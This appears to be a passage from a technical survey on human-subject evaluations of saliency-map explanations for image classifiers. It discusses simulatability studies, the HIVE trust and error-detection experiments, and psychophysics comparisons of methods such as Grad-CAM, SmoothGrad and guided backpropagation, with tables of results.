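Researchers can also ask people to predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation, rather than asking for their opinion of the explanation. This tests simulatability, on the reasoning that someone who has learned how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers score the predictions against the model's actual outputs, so the test does not assume that the model uses human-like features or even that it is accurate.

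Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for a study of this kind. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Only some participants saw saliency maps with the first five images. Nobody saw a map during the test, because a map can reveal the answer without explaining anything.

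The measure of usefulness after K training images is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

where f(x) is the model's prediction for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the guess of a person who trained with maps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the guess of a person who trained on the same images without them. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. On photographs of huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6% of the time after the first round, compared with 55.7% for people without maps, a ratio of 1.39. The ratios after the next two rounds were 1.29 and 1.34, and the overall score was 1.34.

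A control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image, computed without the network. This tested whether people do better just because any highlights make them pay closer attention. Earlier studies of this type lacked such a control, which serves a similar purpose to the random network in a randomisation test.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** As in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, the classifier relied on the background. Half of the examples were misclassified, so knowing about dogs did not help.
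- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families that cannot be told apart by leaf shape, so participants had to discover a strategy they did not already know.
- **Foxes.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail.

The main analyses included the 723 people who passed the screening, about 30 per condition in each task. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no explanation.

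| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control, made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Occlusion, which covers parts of the image, dates back to Zeiler and Fergus. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks. Grad-CAM had clearly the highest score on the huskies but the lowest on the foxes, where no method scored above 1.00. Colin and colleagues suggest from the control's results that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but this is doubtful because the control scored slightly above 1 on the leaves.

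The high scores on huskies and wolves are good evidence that the maps helped people find a fault, but weaker evidence that the maps were faithful, because the control rules out only one kind of uninformative map. A method that ignored the network and always highlighted the background would also have drawn people's attention to the snow and let them predict this classifier well.

### When a better removal score does not help people

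Colin and colleagues also checked whether the deletion test, a common removal test, could have predicted which maps would be useful. Methods' deletion scores were weakly related to their usefulness, and the relationship may even have been negative. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores.

They warn that concentrating on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. Their result is a good reason not to use a deletion score in place of a user study, but it does not show that faithfulness itself conflicts with usefulness. Deletion was the only faithfulness score in the comparison, and Picard and colleagues later showed that its ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels. The two tasks in which maps helped also provide only a dozen pairs of scores.

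The maps for the fox task were about as faithful by the deletion score, and about as simple, as those that had helped elsewhere, so neither property explains why they failed. Colin and colleagues propose that a map shows which regions the model uses but not which features of those regions matter. If a map highlights a fox's ears, a person still does not know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and on the foxes the similarity was high for every method. This is only a correlation across three tasks, but it points to a limit that more accurate maps would not remove.

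An earlier experiment also found only a small benefit. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 pictures. Before each prediction they studied 12 similar images that the network had already classified, and half also saw LRP maps of these examples. Those who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, an only just significant difference (p = 0.045).

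Both groups would have done better by always predicting that the network would answer "yes". The network correctly found the animal in six of the 14 pictures, missed it in four, and reported an animal that was not there in the other four. It therefore answered "yes" for 10 pictures, so that prediction would have been right 71% of the time. Participants could not have known this, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network's mistakes. They expected it to be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in only 42.9%.

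The maps did change what participants noticed. Participants who saw the maps were more likely to name legs, tails and outlines as features the network used, while those who didn't were more likely to name the background or the colours. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that maps could distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which may affect the network but have no specific location in the picture.

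### Believing an explanation and catching an error

A person may also need an explanation to decide whether to accept a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested this use with 950 people in 19 studies, comparing Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image with example patches from their training data.

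In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they believed predictions about bird species.

| Explanation | Believed when correct (%) | Believed when wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |

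Participants believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever type of explanation they saw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. For Grad-CAM, they also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and how well the maps localised the object, so a localisation benchmark did not predict even how convincing people found the maps.

The distinction task made it harder for participants to accept whatever they were shown. They saw explanations for four possible classes of the same image, without the class names, and had to choose the correct class. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when asked to identify the network's prediction in those cases, they were right 53.6% of the time.

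The maps gave some information about what the network had predicted, but did not show that the prediction was wrong. This is not necessarily a fault in the maps. A faithful map shows the evidence a network used, and that evidence can look plausible even when the answer is wrong. A faithful method could therefore fail the distinction task, which measures whether people can use explanations to catch errors.

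Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, and 3.5 after learning how they had done. They still valued the explanations, and would choose a model without them only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones. A survey of users' preferences would not have shown how little the explanations helped them.

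### Two requirements for an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human judgement as evidence of faithfulness still holds, and *HIVE* strengthens it by showing that people readily accept explanations of wrong answers.

The argument for human studies is that a faithful map fails its purpose if nobody can use it. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between a full account of a model, which is too complex to follow, and a simplified one, which may mislead. They expect the most useful explanations to lie in between, and only a study with people can show where.

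The two positions are compatible because they concern different properties. Researchers go wrong when they use a study of one property as evidence about the other, so it helps to separate the questions that studies with people can answer.

| What people do | Question the study answers |
| --- | --- |
| Outline the object or the disease | Does the map locate what an expert would locate? |
| Publish an analysis of the model | Does a new method or agent reach the same conclusions? |
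| Rate a map or a prediction | Is the explanation convincing? |
| Choose the correct prediction | Does the explanation help people catch errors? |
| Predict the model's output | Have people learned how the model behaves? |

Tests on people and tests on the network can give different results for the same saliency methods. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) had 62 people decide whether a face looked happy or angry from only the pixels that a saliency method had ranked highest. The share of pixels shown rose from 5% to 60% in ten steps. People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. When Biessmann and Refiano gave the same partly hidden faces to the network, no method was clearly best.

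This is the opposite of the main result of the randomisation tests, in which the gradient passed and guided backpropagation failed. The reason is probably that guided backpropagation tends to redraw the image, and people read a clearer drawing of a face more easily. Participants were identifying the emotion rather than predicting the network's output, so they could succeed without learning anything about the network.

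When the network was wrong, people also tended to give the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful bias towards following the algorithm. But people saw only the masked face and the answer buttons, not the network's answer. They also chose "I don't know" much less often with guided backpropagation, so some of the extra matches may come from their answering more often. A developer who chose a method by how well people did in this experiment would pick the one whose maps depend least on the network's later layers.
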